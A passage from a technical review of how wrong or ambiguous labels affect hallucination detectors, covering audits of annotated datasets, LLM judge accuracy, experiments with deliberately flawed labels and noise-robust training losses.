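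By the same measure, BERT did much better with random errors on AG-News than with systematic errors on Hausa. Random flips left only 30% of the AG-News labels correct, but BERT reached 85.5% against a ceiling of 94.4%, and so recovered 86% of the gap. About 50% of the Hausa labels were correct, but BERT reached only 47.0% against a ceiling of 83.6%, and so recovered none of the gap.

### What pretraining changes

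Pretraining helps a model learn the intended distinction before it learns the errors in its labels. Zhu, Shen and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on one million, ten million and 100 billion words, then fine-tuned on weak labels. With little pretraining, the model fitted the weak labels faster than the correct ones and struggled to outperform the rules that produced the weak labels at any point in training. With the most pretraining, its predictions at first matched the correct labels more often than the weak ones, even though it was fine-tuned only on the weak ones. Further training made it reproduce more of the rules' mistakes, so early stopping still mattered.

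A companion study, *Task-Adaptive Pre-Training for Boosting Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022), found that more pretraining on unlabelled text from the task improved plain fine-tuning and all four noise-handling methods in each of four noisy settings. Plain fine-tuning gained 4.9 points on Yorùbá but only 0.9 on Hausa, where the word lists were wrong most often.

This limit is understandable because errors that follow a simple pattern are easier to learn than random ones. Suppose a dataset has 100 political headlines that mention Nigeria. If random flips mislabel 40 of them, nothing in the text distinguishes those 40 from the rest, so a model must memorise them one by one. If a word list labels all 100 "Nigeria" instead of "politics", the model can fit every error by learning to respond to one word. Pretraining has already taught it to recognise that word, which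 may make these errors even easier to learn.

An LLM judge's errors can be just as easy to learn. If the judge often wrongly flags answers about long passages, a detector trained on the judge's labels can reproduce those errors by using passage length, which a pretrained model can readily represent. A probe leaves the language model unchanged, but it can learn the same errors if passage length can be recovered from the activations.

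## Audits of the labels used to check model outputs

Whether a detector learns a bias like this depends on the actual errors in its labels. Several research groups have re-examined the labels in datasets of summaries, chatbot answers and fact-checks. Most found that at least 6% of the labels were wrong, and one group found errors in a quarter of the summaries labelled error-free.

### The making of TRIVIA+

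Some hallucination datasets contain errors that an LLM was asked to write, and these errors are unusually easy to spot. Chen and colleagues report that a fine-tuned classifier reached an F1 of 0.996 on one such dataset, HaluEval. The same kind of classifier reached only 0.66 and 0.67 on two datasets of naturally occurring hallucinations.

The natural hallucinations in TRIVIA+ come from models' answers to questions with passages, both taken from five existing datasets. A large commercial model answered first, and only the questions on which its answer shared few words with the reference answer were kept, since those answers were more likely to be wrong. Two smaller models then answered the same questions. Annotators eventually labelled 2,101 answers faithful and 1,123 unfaithful. Half of the passages have more than 2,800 characters, and the longest has 94,000.

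The annotation had three steps:

1. For about a third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more joined them, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two did.
2. The researchers then dropped several annotators whom the Dawid-Skene model rated as inaccurate. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each sentence in the rest of the data.
3. A majority vote settled each sentence's label.

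Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If annotators chose between two labels and made independent mistakes, pairs who agreed would be right 92% of the time. With four labels the figure would be higher, because two mistaken annotators would often choose different labels. The lower measured rate suggests that annotators tend to misread the same sentences.

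Giving each answer the strictest label among its sentences also raises the rate of false alarms. If voting wrongly marked 5% of faithful sentences as unfaithful, this rule would wrongly flag 23% of faithful five-sentence answers.

### What kappa measures

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If A is the share of label pairs that match and C is the share that would match by chance, then

κ = (A − C)/(1 − C).

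If TRIVIA+ annotators had each labelled a random 35% of answers unfaithful, they would have agreed on 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5% of answers. If the reported kappa of 0.46 refers to the two classes faithful and unfaithful, the annotators actually agreed on about 75% of answers.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, if one label is rare. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had several people look for errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 84.5% of the time, more often than in TRIVIA+. But they marked errors in only about 10% of the sections they checked, so they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance, and the chance-corrected score was only 0.15. Nearly all of their agreement was on sections that both thought correct. When at least one annotator in a pair reported an error, both did only 13% of the time.

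### Rechecking the labels that models dispute

Rechecking a whole dataset is expensive, so auditors usually use LLMs to choose which labels people recheck. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues took 160 examples from each of four datasets. Each example pairs a source text with a second text, and its label records whether the source supports the second text. Four LLMs labelled every example under four different prompts, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. Two of the researchers then judged every example on which the LLMs contradicted the original label, without seeing the original label or the LLMs' label.

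| Dataset | Examples | Disputed by the LLMs | Original label wrong | LLMs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 160 | 63 | 27 (17%) | 36 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 160 | 55 | 34 (21%) | 21 |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 160 | 28 | 13 (8%) | 15 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 160 | 36 | 10 (6%) | 26 |

Of the 182 disputed labels, 84 (46%) were wrong. For example, one source text called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled "inconsistent". When the LLMs' confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong, so a developer with little time could check those first.

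*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a larger audit, covering 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking datasets. Four LLMs judged whether a document supported each statement, and at least one of them contradicted the label for 40% of the statements. Three LLM judges then examined the reasoning behind these verdicts, and the 344 statements whose reasoning passed all three went to human reviewers. Two reviewers examined each statement, taking about four minutes on average. They found that the label was wrong for 117 statements, the models were wrong for 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

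The DeFacto dataset contains news summaries with written explanations of their errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rewrote these explanations as lists of separate errors, then prompted an LLM to suggest as many further errors as it could. After the researchers reviewed the suggestions, the number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

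Of the 500 summaries labelled consistent with their source in DeFacto, 128 contained errors. The published counts imply that the researchers removed another 88 because they couldn't decide whether the label was right. Only 284 of the 500, or 57%, kept their label. This is a serious problem for a detector trained on these summaries as examples of sound output.

### Ambiguous cases

In the fact-checking audit, ambiguous statements outnumbered wrong labels, even though Seo and colleagues had already used an LLM to remove statements too vague to check. That step discarded about 42% of what they had collected. They sorted the remaining ambiguous cases by their main cause:

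| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 38% | The document gives only part of a name, and the statement gives all of it |
| Language | 30% | A key phrase has two reasonable readings |
| Outside knowledge | 20% | The reader must know that H₂O is water |
| Numbers | 10% | The document gives 1000.3, and the statement gives 1000 |
| Other | 3% | |

Written guidelines can settle many of these cases, but they may differ between datasets. The TRIVIA+ guidelines let annotators look up general terms on the internet but not facts about particular people, events or dates. A statement that relies on knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United would therefore probably count as "not mentioned". An annotator for another dataset might treat the nickname as common knowledge. A detector trained on both datasets would then be given conflicting labels for the same kind of answer, even though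 each annotator followed the instructions.

With a transition matrix estimated from one dataset's guidelines, labels that follow another dataset's convention would count as errors. A developer should therefore choose one rule and relabel the affected examples before correcting for label noise.

### Errors that annotators miss in medical answers

Cecil and Freedman provide the clearest evidence on missed errors. They collected 541 chatbot answers, mostly about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, and split them into sections at line breaks. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers looked for errors in each section, as did GPT-5. When the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed the section separately. The experts found errors in about 84% of the 834 sections reviewed this way.

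An individual annotator caught only 21% of the errors confirmed by the medical experts and 20% of those confirmed by the fact-checkers. The annotators' reports were usually right, with a precision of 87% against the experts and 75% against the fact-checkers. Many of the missed errors were important, since the experts found a major error 35% of the time when they first looked at a section.

Some of these misses arose because the first annotators and the reviewers had different instructions. The first annotators did not have to verify references, and their form had no category for missing information, but the reviewers often counted faulty references and missing information as errors. The reviewers also read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. Among the reviewers, two medical experts who saw the same section agreed 81% of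 the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

Labels for whole answers miss even more errors. Among answers with three or more sections, most of those given the highest accuracy rating had a confirmed error in at least one section. Among shorter answers with an error in every section, the most common rating was still "fully accurate". A developer who needs reliable labels should therefore ask annotators about small pieces of an answer.

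The same review process found missed errors in MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical chatbot answers. GPT-5 reported errors in some sections that MedExpert's annotators had left unmarked, and medical experts confirmed 78% of these reports. But the experts used a broader definition of error than MedExpert's, and some of the confirmed errors were minor, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during a medical test.

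### Safety labels

Developers also use labels to train models to avoid harmful output. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 sets of such labels, seven of them for different kinds of abuse in one collection of online comments. Its software, Docta, represents each text as a list of numbers, finds the texts most similar to it, and flags its label if it differs from theirs. Docta flagged between 2.2% and 15.1% of the labels in each set, and 6.16% on average.

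These figures are less reliable than those from the other audits because people checked only some of the flagged labels. The two highest rates also partly reflect how the researchers prepared the data. The dataset with the 15.1% rate originally recorded which of two conversations was less harmful. The researchers split each pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, even though both could be harmful. When they kept the pairs together, Docta flagged 5.4%. For the dataset with the 12.4% rate, they cut long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. Without these two datasets, the average rate is 4.5%.

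Docta may also miss many errors. In BeaverTails, a set of chatbot conversations labelled safe or unsafe, it estimated that 15% of the labels in one class and 11% in the other were wrong, but it changed only 7% of all the labels.

The method would probably work poorly on hallucinations, because it assumes that similar texts have the same correct label.

### When annotators nearly always agree

Annotators can be very consistent when someone else has already found the correct answer. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic. One of its datasets has answers from 17 models to 827 questions. Two annotators compared each model's answers with a verified answer and supporting evidence. Their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model, which means about 97% to 99% raw agreement if half of the answers are hallucinated.

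One question from the competition asks when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model answers "1945". An annotator with the verified answer can see that Qabbani graduated from the University of Damascus that year, so the question has a false premise that the reply leaves uncorrected. Without the verified answer, the annotator would have to research Qabbani's life.

The dataset's creators also made labelling easier by removing unclear questions. They settled a common borderline case in advance by telling annotators to count a wrong answer given with clear uncertainty as an ordinary error, not a hallucination. Simple categories also help. In the competition's other dataset, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated but 0.80 for the detailed type of hallucination.

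The task was much harder without the verified answers. The best detectors in the competition were small models that were given only the question and the reply, and their AUROCs were about 0.77. Finding verified answers still takes expertise, and both annotators will repeat any mistake in them.

### Misses, false alarms and length

When human annotators search long answers for errors, they appear to miss real errors more often than they report false ones. In the medical study, errors that annotators missed and the experts confirmed were about 27 times as common as errors that annotators reported and the experts rejected. The way cases were selected for expert review does not explain this difference, because a false alarm nearly always triggered a review, while a missed error triggered one only if someone else reported it. DeFacto shows the same tendency but is weaker evidence, because its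 search for further errors could only add to the total.

The fact-checking audit found the opposite. At least about 70 of its 117 corrections changed a label from "unsupported" to "supported", so the original annotators had wrongly rejected those statements. The models that chose the statements for review may have influenced this result, because a model that tends to classify statements as supported will mostly disagree with "unsupported" labels. But the task also differed, because these annotators judged a single statement against a document, and someone who overlooks the supporting sentence will wrongly reject the statement. Overlooking something in a long text can cause either kind of mistake, and which kind is more common may depend on whether the annotator is looking for an error or for evidence.

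The evidence that length makes labelling harder is mostly indirect. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of length on detectors, not annotators. The table shows F1 on TRIVIA+. SelfCheckGPT compares several answers to the same question.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
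| LLM judge | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Performance barely changes until the passages exceed 5,000 characters, then falls sharply. Some of that fall could come from differences in how many answers in each group are hallucinated, which also affects F1. Factors other than length also cause difficulty. BEGIN had the highest error rate of the four datasets that Nahum and colleagues examined, although dialogue replies like the one about Clinton can be very short.

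### How accurate LLM judges are

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was the judge that agreed with 74.9% of the TRIVIA+ labels. Chen and colleagues also tested it on RAGTruth and Dolly, two other sets of answers based on supplied passages. GPT-5, released in 2025, did better on the medical answers, but the results aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ.

| Judge and test | Precision | Recall |
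|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on TRIVIA+ | 60% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RAGTruth | 48% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Dolly | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5 on medical answers, against experts | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5 on medical answers, against fact-checkers | 90% | 80% |

The judge's precision on RAGTruth is low mostly because hallucinations are rare in that dataset. The published scores imply that about 18% of the test answers were hallucinated and that the judge wrongly flagged about 20% of the rest. Its false-alarm rate on TRIVIA+ was higher, at 29%.

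GPT-5's scores are somewhat inflated because its own reports helped determine which sections the reviewers saw. When Cecil and Freedman ran it again and scored the new reports against the same reference labels, its precision and recall fell, but it still caught far more errors than an individual annotator. Measured against only the errors that all the first annotators agreed on, its precision would have been 2%, because they had agreed on an error in just six sections.

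The two judges also tended to make different kinds of mistakes. On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised about three false alarms for every hallucination it missed, whereas GPT-5 raised 62 false alarms and missed 173 sections in which the medical experts found errors. A judge's error rates on one task therefore may not apply to another.

Correcting the human labels improves the measured accuracy of judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1, averaged over the two classes, rose from 76.0% to 86.0% after Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous statements. Part of this gain comes from reviewing only labels that other LLMs had disputed. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved the scores of nearly all the LLMs they tested. On TRIVIA+, however, adding three examples that the judge had previously got wrong made almost no difference.

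Finding every error in a text is harder than giving one verdict on the whole text. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four large models, including GPT-4o, to list the errors in each DeFacto summary, the best F1 score was 0.67.

Stronger models have appeared since most of these tests, so current judges are probably more accurate. But detector builders don't always use the strongest judge available. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, to label some of the answers for *LEMON*, a detector designed to work on models it was not trained on.

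### Shared blind spots

An LLM judge may overlook the same falsehoods as the model it grades, especially if the two learned from similar text. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found evidence for one version of this problem. Their judges often accepted details that were true but absent from the source, apparently because the details matched what the judges had learned in training. Such a judge might accept the casualty figure in the Gettysburg answer even when asked only whether the answer is faithful to the passage. The judges also made the opposite mistake of marking omissions from the summary as errors, although the prompt limited the check to what the summary contained.

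None of these audits tests whether judges are more lenient towards their own model family. Testing this would require comparing how often a judge misses errors in answers from its own family with how often it misses them in equally difficult answers from other families.

Most of the audits recheck a label only if an LLM disputes it, so they would also miss many errors that the LLM shares with the annotators. In the fact-checking audit, no person re-examined 1,405 of the 1,749 statements. If 5% of those labels were wrong, another 70 errors would raise the share of wrong labels from 6.7% to 10.7%. Shared errors do occur, since the medical reviewers received 35 sections that should have contained a deliberately introduced error but in which neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had reported one. Auditors could estimate how many errors they are missing by having people recheck a random sample of the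 undisputed labels.

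## Hallucination detectors trained on deliberately flawed labels

To measure how much wrong labels harm a detector, Chen and colleagues trained the same detectors on correct and deliberately flawed versions of the TRIVIA+ labels, then scored them against correct labels. Their fine-tuned detector had a lower F1 when trained on any of the flawed versions than when trained on the correct one, but the test set was too small to establish how much harm the errors did or which kind did the most.

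### Four sets of flawed labels

One set consists of the LLM judge's own verdicts, about 25% of which are wrong. The researchers made the other three by changing 15% of the final human labels:

- For the "dissenting worker" set, they picked an annotator at random and used that person's label wherever it differed from the final one. They added more annotators until they reached 15%. This imitates poor training of annotators.
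- For the "dissenting label" set, they replaced final labels with dissenting ones at random, whoever had given them. This imitates imperfect quality control.
- For the "random flip" set, they reversed labels at random, including labels on which every annotator had agreed.

Suppose two annotators consider an answer faithful and a third, Ann, does not. If the dissenting-worker scheme picks Ann, it changes this label and every other label she disputed to match her judgments. If she habitually treats background details as unsupported, the detector can learn that habit. The dissenting-label scheme might change this label but leave most of the others she disputed unchanged, which makes her habit harder to learn.

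Some of these dissenting labels may be correct. If three annotators choose between two labels, each is right 77% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a lone dissenter is right 23% of the time. The two dissenting sets may therefore contain fewer wrong labels than the random flips.

### Results on correct test labels

The fine-tuned detector was Mistral-7B, trained with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. Chen and colleagues excluded the longest 16% of the training examples, leaving about 1,730 answers. Roughly 260 of these had wrong labels at 15% noise and 430 at 25%. The exclusion may also have removed some of the answers that annotators and judges find hardest to label.

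The other two detectors were prompts for the LLM judge. The few-shot prompt included three examples that the judge had previously misclassified. The researchers made the optimised prompt by running the few-shot prompt through an automatic prompt-improvement tool. The table gives F1 scores measured against correct test labels.

| Labels used for training or examples | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Few-shot prompt | Optimised prompt |
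|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.670 |
| LLM judge | 0.643 | – | – |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 0.692 | 0.675 |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 0.685 | 0.675 |
| Random flip | 0.631 | 0.687 | 0.656 |

The prompts have no scores for the judge's labels, presumably because a judge cannot misclassify an answer when its own verdict counts as correct.

The fine-tuned model's F1 fell by between 0.020 and 0.032. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.52, and a fall of 0.03 removes about a fifth of the detector's advantage over that baseline.

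The published scores also imply roughly how many of the 224 hallucinated test answers the fine-tuned model caught and how many of the 421 sound answers it wrongly flagged.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.7% | 173 | 125 |
| LLM judge | 70.1% | 174 | 142 |
| Dissenting worker | 69.8% | 172 | 142 |
| Dissenting label | 68.4% | 175 | 154 |
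| Random flip | 73.2% | 148 | 96 |

With the judge's labels and the two dissenting sets, the detector caught about as many hallucinations as before but raised more false alarms. With random flips, it flagged far fewer answers and made three fewer mistakes in total than the detector trained on correct labels. The random errors are unlikely to have improved the detector. F1 often changes little over a range of thresholds, so small chance differences can determine whether the threshold with the highest F1 is strict or lenient.

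### Why three examples do less harm

During fine-tuning, every label affects the model's weights, so hundreds of wrong labels can change how the model classifies all later answers. A few-shot prompt contains only three labels and doesn't change the weights. It also includes written criteria for what counts as a hallucination, which the judge can follow even if an example contradicts them.

The few-shot prompts probably contained wrong labels. If 15% of the labels are flipped at random and the judge is right 75% of the time, the judge disagrees with about 32% of the labels. In about a third of these disagreements, the label is wrong and the judge is right. Three examples drawn from the disagreements would include at least one wrong label 72% of the time.

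The scores hardly changed, probably because the judge made little use of the examples. Even correct examples did not improve on the F1 of 0.694 that the judge reached without any. Wrong labels can do little harm to a detector that correct labels do not help, so this result does not show that prompting is a good way to learn from flawed labels.

### Do random errors do less harm?

Chen and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how label noise affects hallucination detection. In their introduction, they list as a finding that noise that depends on the example, unlike random noise, significantly hinders detection. In their results section, they report no significant difference between the two kinds of noise. Both statements appear in their May 2026 preprint and remain, with the same scores, in the version published at the ACL conference in July.

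The scores support only the statement in the results section. Training on randomly flipped labels led to the lowest F1 but the highest accuracy, while training on the judge's labels led to the highest F1 of the four flawed sets.

The comparison also changes the number of errors along with the kind of error. Chen and colleagues give the noise level as 15% throughout, but it is about 25% for the judge's labels. By the formula in the theory section, 1,730 labels with 15% random flips are worth about 850 correct ones. The judge's labels would be worth only about 490, even if its errors were class-conditional. A fair test would use the same noise rate for both sets of labels, and ideally the same miss and false-alarm rates.

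There are good reasons to expect a difference. BERT coped much better with random flips than with errors from keyword rules. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers in reinforcement learning, finds a similar pattern and uses it to explain an apparent contradiction in that field. According to the review, studies that found imperfect verifiers good enough examined random flips, while those that found noisy data destructive examined wrong labels that followed the model's own errors.

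The way Chen and colleagues chose thresholds may have hidden part of the harm from the flawed labels. They set each threshold to maximise F1 on the correct test labels, because the share of hallucinations differed between the validation and test sets. They acknowledge that this may make the scores optimistic. It can also correct the shift in threshold that a judge's unequal error rates cause, and a developer who has only the judge's labels could not make that correction.

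Chen and colleagues also kept the version of the model with the best validation AUROC, but did not report whether the validation labels were flawed. If those labels were correct, they were a trusted set that helped stop training at the right time.

### Whether the losses exceed chance

The test set has 645 answers. The appendix has tables of hallucination rates "in the TRIVIA+ test split", but their counts add up to 3,224, the size of the whole dataset. Anyone who took 3,224 as the size of the test set would underestimate the sampling error by more than half.

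With 645 answers, the 95% margin of error for an F1 of 0.663 is about ±0.047. That range, 0.616 to 0.710, includes the scores of all four detectors trained on flawed labels. However, it overstates the uncertainty in the differences between detectors' scores, because every detector was tested on the same answers and an unusually hard test set would lower all their scores.

The margin of error for the difference between two detectors' scores depends on how often the detectors disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the answers, the margin is about ±0.04 for F1, and none of the losses exceeds it. A loss of 0.03 would exceed the margin only if they disagreed on fewer than about 11% of the answers, and two detectors that are each wrong almost 30% of the time could easily disagree more often than that.

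The fall of 4.3 percentage points in accuracy with dissenting labels is stronger evidence of harm, because it exceeds the margin of error, which is about ±3.4 points if the detectors differ on 20% of the answers. But it is also the largest of the four changes in accuracy, and the most extreme of several results is more likely to reflect chance.

These margins account only for the choice of test answers. Fine-tuning the same model again on the same labels could also give a different score, and Chen and colleagues report only one score for each set of labels. They compare all four flawed sets with a single result for correct labels. If that result was unusually good by chance, all four flawed sets would look harmful, so the four drops in F1 are weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be.

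The same data could support a more conclusive experiment. If two detectors differ on 20% of the answers, about 2,300 test answers would give an 80% chance of detecting a true F1 difference of 0.03. Researchers could divide all 3,224 answers into five parts and train five detectors on each set of labels, testing each detector on the part left out of its training. They could repeat the training to measure how much the scores vary.

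### Other tests with random flips

*HaluNet* (2025) describes a detector that uses a language model's internal signals. Its developers randomly flipped some of the training labels for Llama3-8B's answers to questions from the SQuAD dataset. AUROC was stable with 5% to 20% flipped and fell more visibly at 30%. Theory predicts a similar pattern, since a set of labels with 20% flipped at random is as informative as a correct set 36% of its size, and with 30% flipped, only 16% of its size. The developers consider the result consistent with training on an LLM judge's imperfect labels. But a judge's errors are not random, so the test does not show that the detector would tolerate them.

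*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) presents CES, a detector that uses a reference distribution of how uncertain a model is about its tokens. Flipping up to half of the labels used to build this reference barely changed the median AUROC across 80 combinations of model and dataset, with 30 repetitions at each noise level.

With half of them flipped at random, the labels are no better than coin tosses. If CES works as well with those labels as with correct ones, it evidently doesn't need labels for this step. The researchers call this remarkable robustness, and it is useful to a developer without labels, but it shows little about how detectors trained on labels respond to errors in them.

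### Removing errors instead of adding them

Nahum and colleagues instead tried to remove natural errors from training labels. They fine-tuned two versions of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to judge whether a source supports a text. One version had already been trained on a similar task. When LLM predictions contradicted a training label with enough confidence, they either deleted the example or reversed its label. They scored the fine-tuned models on test labels that experts had corrected, and averaged the scores over five runs.

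Deleting examples and reversing their labels each improved the detectors when the researchers acted only on the LLMs' most confident contradictions, about 9% of the labels. The largest improvement was 4%. Reversing labels worked better than deleting examples, probably because it kept more training data. As a control, Nahum and colleagues deleted or reversed the same number of labels at random, and the results stayed close to those for the unaltered data. The improvement therefore came from targeting the labels the LLMs disputed, not from having less data or a little random noise.

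Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing relabelling for hallucination detection. Its main weakness is that any errors the LLMs shared with the original annotators remained in both the training and test data.

Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, cleaned the training data of AlignScore, an earlier detector. Some negative examples were program-generated answers that were meant to be wrong but matched the correct answer, so the researchers removed those that were too similar to it. A model of the same type as AlignScore, trained on a cleaned tenth of the data, scored 84.1, compared with 83.2 for AlignScore, which was trained on all 4.7 million examples. However, the researchers also dropped four datasets, excluded long passages and changed how they presented questions, so the comparison does not show how much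 of the improvement came from correcting labels.

### Robust training or stronger judges

Chen and colleagues did not try any loss correction, sample selection or relabelling method on their flawed labels. They designed the four sets so that other researchers could apply methods from the noisy-label literature to hallucination detection, and they call for this work. Forward correction would be easy to try first, because researchers can calculate the judge's error rates exactly from the final human labels.

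*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) reports that standard noisy-label methods usually made detectors of machine-written text less accurate. The paper attributes this to the labels being correct but inexact, which makes methods designed to find wrong labels a poor fit. Hallucination datasets contain both wrong labels and ambiguous cases, so a method that treats every doubtful label as an error could make hallucination detectors less accurate too.

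Better judges could also make robust training less necessary. On TRIVIA+, the LLM judge, which used no training labels, had a higher F1 than Mistral-7B fine-tuned on correct labels. On RAGTruth, however, the fine-tuned model had the higher F1, at 0.671 against 0.617. Nahum and colleagues found that GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.93 on corrected labels, compared with 0.91 and 0.80 for their fine-tuned detectors, although GPT-4 had helped to select the labels for correction. Seo and colleagues found that training models to reason raised F1 on their corrected fact-checking data from 78.1 to 81.7 for a version of Llama 3.3 and from 81.2 to 82.9 for a version of Qwen2.5.

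Some developers will still want to train a detector, because running a large judge on every answer is slower and more expensive than running a probe. A stronger judge would give them better training labels, but combining labels from several judges may work better than using only the strongest one. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), detectors trained on a weighted combination of several LLMs' labels outperformed detectors trained only on labels from o4-mini, the strongest of those LLMs.

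## Detectors trained on machine-made labels

Several hallucination detectors use techniques from research on noisy labels, usually as one part of a larger system. Their developers train them on labels that no person has checked, such as a model's stated confidence or a judge model's verdict. Few of these developers measure what the noise handling contributes. In the tests they report, changing the source of the labels often affects results more than the noise handling does.

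### Stated confidence as a label

Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, use noise-handling techniques most openly. Their detector, IRIS, learns from statements without labels:

1. Ask a language model (Llama-3.1-8B in the main tests) to reason about whether a statement is true and then give a verdict.
2. Record the model's activations at the last token of this reply.
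3. Ask the model for the probability that the statement is true. This number, ỹ, is a soft label, meaning a probability instead of a definite class.
4. Train a small neural network to predict ỹ from the activations.

Step 4 handles noise in two ways. Bootstrapping replaces the label with the target t = βỹ + (1 − β)ŷ, where ŷ is the network's current prediction. The loss is symmetric cross-entropy,

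−[t ln ŷ + (1 − t) ln(1 − ŷ)] − φ[ŷ ln t + (1 − ŷ) ln(1 − t)],

where φ sets the weight of the reversed term. If the model says 0.9, the network predicts 0.3 and β is 0.8, the target is 0.78.

Srey and colleagues tested IRIS on about 6,300 short factual statements (True-False), 3,800 ChatGPT answers (HaluEval2) and 3,600 passages in which six models continued Wikipedia articles (HELM). The table gives accuracy against known facts or human labels.

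| Method | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's own verdict after reasoning | 87.5% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| IRIS | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Same network trained on correct labels | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o's verdict | 91.0% | 75.6% | 69.6% |

If Llama's verdicts are about as accurate as its stated confidence, IRIS closed 77% of the accuracy gap between its labels and the ceiling on True-False, 61% on HaluEval2 and 40% on HELM. The remaining gap does not prove that the label errors were systematic, because random errors can also leave a gap when training data is limited. Each topic in HaluEval2 has only about 600 training answers, and if 39% of their labels were wrong at random, they would be about as useful as 30 correctly labeled answers.

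The HaluEval2 average also includes one uninformative result. On open-domain questions, IRIS and two networks trained on correct labels all scored 93.22%. All three probably gave every answer the same label, which would be correct for about 93% of them.

### What the noise handling contributed

Srey and colleagues varied β and φ on HELM and report that bootstrapping and the reversed term both improved accuracy. They show the results only in a chart, so the size of the gains is unclear. They also warn that β needs careful tuning and that accuracy drops considerably when φ exceeds 1. They measured accuracy against correct labels, so a developer without such labels could not tune β or φ this way.

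The formula gives a reason to expect little from bootstrapping in this form. Under ordinary cross-entropy, a label pulls on the network's log-odds with strength t − ŷ, and here

t − ŷ = β(ỹ − ŷ).

In the example above, bootstrapping reduces the pull from 0.60 to 0.48. It reduces every other label's pull by the same factor, whether the label is right or wrong. IRIS trains with Adam, which rescales its steps to the typical size of the pull, so most of this reduction would cancel out. This reasoning assumes that the program treats t as a fixed number at each step. If it doesn't, bootstrapping also adds the penalty on uncertain predictions described earlier.

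The reversed term does give more weight to confident labels. With t fixed, it pulls the prediction toward 0 or 1 in proportion to ln[t/(1 − t)], so a target of 0.95 counts about seven times as much as a target of 0.60. This helps if the model is right more often when it is confident, but does harm if the model confidently repeats a misconception.

The source of the labels made a much larger measured difference. Srey and colleagues also trained the network on labels from SAR, a score based on how uncertain a model's words are across repeated answers. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 73.9% on True-False and from 68.4% to 66.1% on HELM, but rose from 70.6% to 74.4% on HaluEval2. The network was still 7 to 14 points more accurate than SAR alone, although SAR's accuracy depends on a cut-off that assumes half of the statements are false.

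Sometimes the labels contain nothing to learn from, and no loss function can recover a distinction they lack. When the worked examples in the prompt always ended in "false", the model's stated confidence dropped to zero for every statement. On mathematical questions, a poorly worded prompt produced a confidence of zero for most answers.

An earlier detector, MIND, fails in a different way. It has a model continue a Wikipedia article and labels the continuation a hallucination if its names differ from those in the original. The true statement that Marie Curie was the first woman to win the Davy Medal can therefore be labeled a hallucination. In tests by Srey and colleagues, MIND's network was about 70% accurate on held-out labels of this kind but only 51% to 54% accurate on the three datasets. The tests put MIND at some disadvantage, because it normally reads the activations of the model that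 wrote the text and here it read another model's.

### Why absolute error did worse

In theory, absolute error, unlike cross-entropy, tolerates symmetric noise. But when Srey and colleagues trained IRIS with absolute error, it reached only 62.5% accuracy, and with squared error it reached 58.2%. They do not name the dataset, but it is probably HELM, because the result directly follows the chart of HELM accuracy. If so, absolute error lowered accuracy by about six points.

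Slow training is a likely cause. As the theory section explained, absolute error barely corrects a confidently wrong prediction, and squared error has the same weakness. If the network gives a statement a probability of 0.99 and the target is 0.2, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the log-odds is only 0.016. Training lasted at most ten epochs, and the theorem identifies the classifier with the lowest expected loss but doesn't guarantee that training will find it in that time.

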